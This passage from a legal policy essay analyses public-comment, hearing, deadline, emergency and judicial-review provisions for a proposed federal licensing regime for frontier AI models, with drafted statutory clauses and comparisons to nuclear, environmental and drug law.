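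Written answers take staff time and can encourage officials to write for judges. The agency could limit both problems by answering each issue once, however many people raised it.

### Mass comments and comments written by machines

Most proposed rules attract few comments, but a small number attract very large comment campaigns. Marcum and Paine (2026), in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, counted 19.77 million published comments across 62,432 rulemaking dockets on regulations.gov, the government's main comment site. The average of about 317 per docket is misleading because a few dockets account for much of the total. Published comments rose from about 279,000 a year in 2008–2015 to 1.52 million a year in 2016–2025. A famous company's new model could easily draw a very large campaign.

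The reported number of comments can also be badly wrong. According to *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026), Regulations.gov used to let anyone who attached a file claim that it represented up to 999,999 people. When Marcum and Haddad tested this, the count for one docket rose from 310 to more than a million. Reporters cited 500,000 comments on a proposal about federal grants when the true figure was about 164,000. The government removed the question about how many people a file represented from the form in September 2026.

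False names are a more serious problem. In June 2025, a Southern California air regulator voted 7–5 against fees on gas furnaces and water heaters after receiving more than 20,000 comments through CiviClick, an advocacy platform that uses AI. When the agency contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, five replied, and three of them knew nothing about the messages, according to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. Five replies are too few to estimate how many comments were false. The campaign may not have decided the vote, because almost 40 local governments opposed the fees and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue.

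A bill in Congress would address some of this for rulemaking. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9643* (2026) would require agencies to check, as far as possible, that a human submitted each electronic comment, and to label mass comments. A House committee approved the bill 24–19 in July, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026). But the bill defines a comment as a submission under section 553(c), the provision on rulemaking, so it would not cover comments on an AI license. The substitute also dropped a provision of the original bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026), that would have let agencies post one sample of a mass comment with a count of the copies.

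> The agency shall consider the content of comments and give no weight to their number. It may answer similar comments together. Anyone who submits a comment in another person's name shall certify that the person consented, and a paid organizer shall disclose who is paying. The agency shall not reject a comment because its author used AI.

The last sentence protects people who use AI to write in a second language or to understand a long safety case. A good technical point is also useful whether or not AI helped produce it.

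One person with a capable model could send 10,000 different comments, each making a specific and plausible claim. Grouping similar comments would not help much because these would all differ, and the duty to answer significant comments could overwhelm the staff. The agency could limit the length and number of submissions per person, and require anyone who reports a model's dangerous behavior to give enough detail for the staff to reproduce it. Those details could be dangerous, so the agency would need a confidential channel for them and would publish only a summary.

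The agency would probably use AI to sort comments too. A post on the administrative law blog Notice & Comment argues that disclosing this lets outsiders check whether the tools are faulty or biased. The statute should also bar the agency from sorting comments with the applicant's model, which might be worse at detecting criticism of itself.

### Hearings and parties

If Congress wanted a hearing, the statute would have to specify what kind, when and for what purpose.

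> The agency shall hold a public hearing, in person and online, after publishing its draft finding and at least 10 days before comments close. The officials responsible for the decision shall attend and answer questions about the evidence. Section 554 of title 5 does not apply to this hearing.

The provision letting people speak about the merits is based on section 165(a)(2) of the Clean Air Act. The timing requirement would rule out a webinar held before the agency's experts had evaluated the AI model. The 10 days would give people time to include what they learned in their written comments.

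The best objection to a national hearing is that it would be mostly symbolic. A two-hour hearing would let 40 people speak for three minutes each, when many millions might want to. The agency could reserve some time for people with technical evidence and assign the rest by lottery, but an AI hearing would still probably add less to written comments than a meeting near a proposed power plant does. Its main benefit would be that people could ask officials why they accepted a particular test.

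Congress could instead offer a trial-type hearing to people with a real factual dispute.

> If a request shows a genuine dispute about a fact that matters to the approval, the agency shall decide that dispute on the record after a hearing under sections 554, 556 and 557 of title 5.

This clause combines the trigger words of section 554 with the limits that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) puts on contentions. The hearing could follow a comment period, which might settle some disputes first. *The Rediscovered Stages of Agency Adjudication* (2022) recommends thinking of agency adjudication as a series of stages, whereas lawyers usually ask whether a whole proceeding is formal or informal.

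The statute must then define who can be a party, because the affected-interest test in section 189(a) could admit almost everyone or almost nobody.

> The agency shall admit any state attorney general who asks, and up to five organizations that can best present affected interests no other party represents.

The limit on numbers follows the D.C. Circuit's 1966 decision on television audiences. In *Public Participation in Administrative Hearings* (1971), the Administrative Conference recommended that agencies choose participants by considering factors such as the issues, each group's interest and what it could add. An agency might choose the five mildest critics, so the statute should require it to give reasons for refusing anyone. The attorneys general would not need the agency to choose them.

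Groups would also need money for experts. California's utilities regulator can make utilities pay the reasonable costs of customer groups that contribute substantially to its decisions. An AI agency could use application fees to cover similar costs.

### Four models in seven weeks

Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on November 18, 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026). If each model needed 30 days of comment and another 15 for answers and a decision, Google at that pace would have an average of about 3.7 proceedings open at once (45 days × 4 models ÷ 49 days). Four developers working at the same pace would have about 15.

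Someone who followed only Google would get a new safety case every 12 days, with two or three comment periods open at once, and few volunteers could keep up with that. Comments would probably get worse as the number of proceedings grew, so the statute should reserve the full procedure for significant changes.

> A newly trained model requires public comment unless the agency finds in writing that it is no more dangerous than a model already approved after comment. A change to an approved model requires comment if it would publish the weights, give the model a new kind of access or autonomy, weaken a safeguard or materially increase a dangerous ability. The agency shall compare each change with the last version on which the public could comment.

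The clause borrows from the pesticide law's "changed use pattern", the nuclear law's "no significant hazards" test and Title V's tiers of permit changes. Its last sentence would stop a developer from splitting one large change into 10 small ones.

If only one of the four models needed the full procedure, Google would have an average of 0.9 full proceedings open. The agency could publish its reasons for exempting the other three and give people seven days to argue that it had misclassified them. Those comment periods would be open less than half the time. If two models needed the full procedure, the average would rise to 1.8, which is still manageable. Developers could also submit related models in one application.

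| Rule | Average number of full proceedings open for one developer |
|---|---|
| Comment on all four models | 3.7 |
| Comment on two of the four | 1.8 |
| Comment on one of the four | 0.9 |

The weak point is the agency's finding that a new model is no more dangerous, because the agency's tests might miss an ability that nobody expected. This risk is why the clause requires comment by default and why the seven days matter. Urgent safety fixes should take effect immediately, and any dispute about their classification should be resolved afterward.

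### When the agency misses a deadline

> The agency shall decide within 45 days of publishing its draft finding, and may extend this period once by 30 days if it publishes its reasons. If it misses the deadline, the model remains unapproved, the agency shall refund the developer's fee, and the developer or a commenter may ask a court to order a decision.

The law on new chemicals has worked roughly this way since 2016. If the Environmental Protection Agency misses its deadline, it must refund the company's fee, but the company still cannot start manufacturing until the agency finishes its review.

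The alternative is automatic approval. Under federal merger law, companies may generally complete a deal if the government has not acted by the end of the waiting period. Under a similar rule for AI, an agency could approve a controversial model by doing nothing, without answering any public comments.

Automatic approval can also prevent judicial review. In 2014 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission split evenly over the results of a New England electricity auction, so the prices took effect without an order. In *Public Citizen v. FERC* (2016), the D.C. Circuit held that it had no agency action to review. Congress changed the law on such deadlocks in 2018.

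Developers would reply that an agency could kill a product by ignoring its application. This is a serious concern, especially for a small company, and a fee refund would hardly compensate for losing several months of sales. Letting the capped preview continue while a court considered the delay would help more.

### Emergencies and national security

On June 12, 2026, the Trump administration used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), this effectively forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock calls this a de facto licensing regime and objects that the company got no due process. The public also had no formal say in the decision.

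Most decisions under export control law are exempt from the main procedural and judicial review sections of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). An administration could therefore make its most important AI decisions under that law and use the new licensing statute only for easy cases.

The APA's exceptions for military and foreign affairs functions create a similar risk. Courts read them narrowly, but an AI agency would have a better argument than most agencies for invoking them if a model could find weaknesses in foreign computer networks. A statute that only required the agency to "follow section 553" could bring in that section's exceptions along with its comment period. It would be safer to spell out the right to comment in full.

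> These procedures apply to every approval of a covered model for civilian use, even if the approval involves a military or foreign affairs function. Except in an emergency under this Act, no official may use another law to approve or block the general release of a covered model because of its dangerous abilities.

Section 8 of the July FRONTIER Act contains a similar limit for imminent catastrophic risks. The main objection is that the president may need to act within hours, so the statute also needs an emergency power.

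> If waiting would create an imminent risk of catastrophe, the agency may approve, restrict or suspend a model for up to 45 days without prior comment. It shall publish the order and its reasons within 3 days, and take comment before renewing the order. It may not use this power to approve the publication of weights.

The 45-day period matches the one for provisional orders in the July bill. The FDA must likewise publish a notice explaining each emergency authorization of a medical product. The limits matter because officials can come to rely on exceptions. In 2025 the administration told agencies to use the APA's "good cause" exemption to repeal rules without comment, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *President Trump Is Shutting Out the US Public from Government Decisions*. An agency might still renew an AI emergency order repeatedly, but it would have to go through a public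 process each time.

Some evidence would be classified even without an emergency. Section 181 of the Atomic Energy Act (42 U.S.C. § 2231) applies the APA to agency action under the Act, but requires the NRC to create "parallel procedures" for secret information. These must protect the information with "minimum impairment of the procedural rights" that people would otherwise have.

> If evidence is classified, the agency shall publish an unclassified summary and invite comments on the evidence from at least three experts with security clearances who work for neither the agency nor the developer.

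Three experts are a poor substitute for the public, especially since the agency would choose them, but they could still point out a bad test that nobody else outside the government was allowed to see.

### Limits on the agency, and judicial review

> The agency may add to these procedures. It may not reduce them by rule, order, guidance or waiver, or by reinterpreting this Act.

The Clean Air Act has a similar one-way rule for states, which may generally set stricter pollution limits than the federal ones, but not weaker ones. The AI statute's clause is meant to prevent a repeat of what happened to mandatory reactor hearings. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission defended its decision not to take comment on the new format partly by saying it had changed the procedures several times before without comment.

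A fixed procedure could become a burden as AI changes. Bullock considers broad rulemaking power one of the main strengths of the June draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, because an agency could add detail that vague state laws lack. But he was writing about audits and safety reports, where an agency will learn a lot from experience. The right to comment for 30 days doesn't need to be updated for technical reasons in the same way. Congress could require the agency to report on the procedures every three years, and Congress could then decide whether to change them.

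The statute should also specify how it interacts with other laws. Under section 559 of the APA, a later statute changes the APA's procedures only if it does so expressly.

> Section 554 of title 5 applies only to trial-type hearings under this Act. The agency shall consider physical harm to the environment in its safety finding. That review satisfies the National Environmental Policy Act for the approval of a model, but not for any federal decision about a data center or power plant.

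The first sentence would avoid a repeat of the 50 years of litigation over the word "hearing". The others draw on court decisions that excuse environmental agencies from duplicating their own reviews. Environmental groups might object to a new exemption, but the National Environmental Policy Act probably wouldn't apply to most model approvals without it. The groups would also gain a definite requirement that the licensing agency consider whether a model could, for example, damage a chemical plant.

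> Anyone who commented, or who could not reasonably have raised an issue in time, has 60 days to ask the D.C. Circuit to review the decision. The court may cancel an approval if the agency violated these procedures. A lawsuit does not by itself suspend an approval.

Like the review clause in Title V, this clause protects people who comment without becoming parties. Rival developers might comment on each other's models just to be able to sue, but the short deadline and the clause's last sentence would limit the harm.

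Congress cannot remove the constitutional requirement that a challenger show a concrete injury, and a widely shared risk might not qualify. A challenger could have a better case if the agency withheld a test result that the statute required it to publish. In *Federal Election Commission v. Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court let voters sue over campaign information that they said the law entitled them to see, even though many other people lacked it too.

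### Three packages

These clauses can be combined in at least three ways. Each package below includes the notice, the draft finding, the evidence, the deadlines and the limits on exceptions. The time needed for a trial-type hearing is an estimate based on the NRC's fastest new track, which has a target of at least 147 days.

| | Comment only | Comment plus public hearing | Trial-type hearing on request |
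|---|---|---|---|
| What an outsider gets | The evidence, 30 days to comment and a written answer | The same, plus a chance to question officials | The same as comment only, plus a chance to contest the evidence before an independent presiding officer |
| Who can use it | Anyone | Anyone can comment, but few can speak | Anyone can comment, but only admitted parties can take part in the hearing |
| Time after the draft finding | 45 days | 45 days, with the hearing around day 15 | About 147 days if there is a hearing |
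| Average number open at Google's pace, if all four models go through it | 3.7 | 3.7 | 12 |
| Average number open if one in four does | 0.9 | 0.9 | 3 |
| Main cost | Staff time to answer comments | More staff time, and a risk of theater | Long delays, lawyers and experts |

A comment-only process would probably give the public most of what it needs for most models, because a good written comment can identify a faulty test and force an answer. Its main weakness is that nobody outside the agency can question the developer. If the safety case left out a worrying result, commenters might never know to ask about it.

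A public hearing would add little time because it would take place during the comment period. It makes most sense for a model with an important new ability, or for a release that many people find alarming. Attendance would probably be poor at a hearing on a fourth model in seven weeks.

A trial-type hearing would be the best way to find out whether a developer had hidden or misrepresented something, because the developer's staff would have to testify under oath. Watching an expert under cross-examination would add little in disputes about a model's behavior, since both sides can often rerun the test. The delay would be very hard on developers. In 147 days, a developer working at Google's pace would have 12 newer models ready. The legal costs would be harder on challengers than on developers.

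Congress could combine the packages by requiring public comment for all significant models, a public hearing for major new abilities, and a trial-type hearing only before a developer publishes the weights of a very capable model. Because publishing weights is irreversible, it could justify a delay of several months.

### The case for adding no procedures

Congress could reasonably leave the public out of individual approvals. People could still comment on the general safety standards, which expert staff would apply to each model. New drug approval works broadly like this. The FDA does not have to take public comment on each application, and few people think that a 30-day comment period would make drugs much safer. The agency does sometimes consult panels of outside experts at meetings where members of the public can speak.

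Opponents of more procedure also have some arguments about AI that they do not have about drugs. The most important evidence may be too dangerous to publish, so the public would have to comment without seeing it. Machine-written comments could waste the time of the few officials who understand the models. Even a short delay might keep a useful security tool from hospitals and banks while attackers used a foreign model that needed no license.

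These arguments are strong for routine updates, and they might become strong for most models once the agency had clear standards and a good record. They are much weaker at the beginning. Drug reviewers can rely on decades of experience with clinical trials, but an AI agency would have to decide in its first few approvals which tests to trust and how much danger to accept, and those policy choices affect everyone.

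If Congress still wanted no comment period, it could require the agency to publish each application when it arrived and to publish the agency's evidence and reasons when it decided. This would add almost no delay. Outsiders could write to the agency under section 555(b) during the review and check its work afterward, but the agency would not have to answer them, even if they had found a serious mistake.
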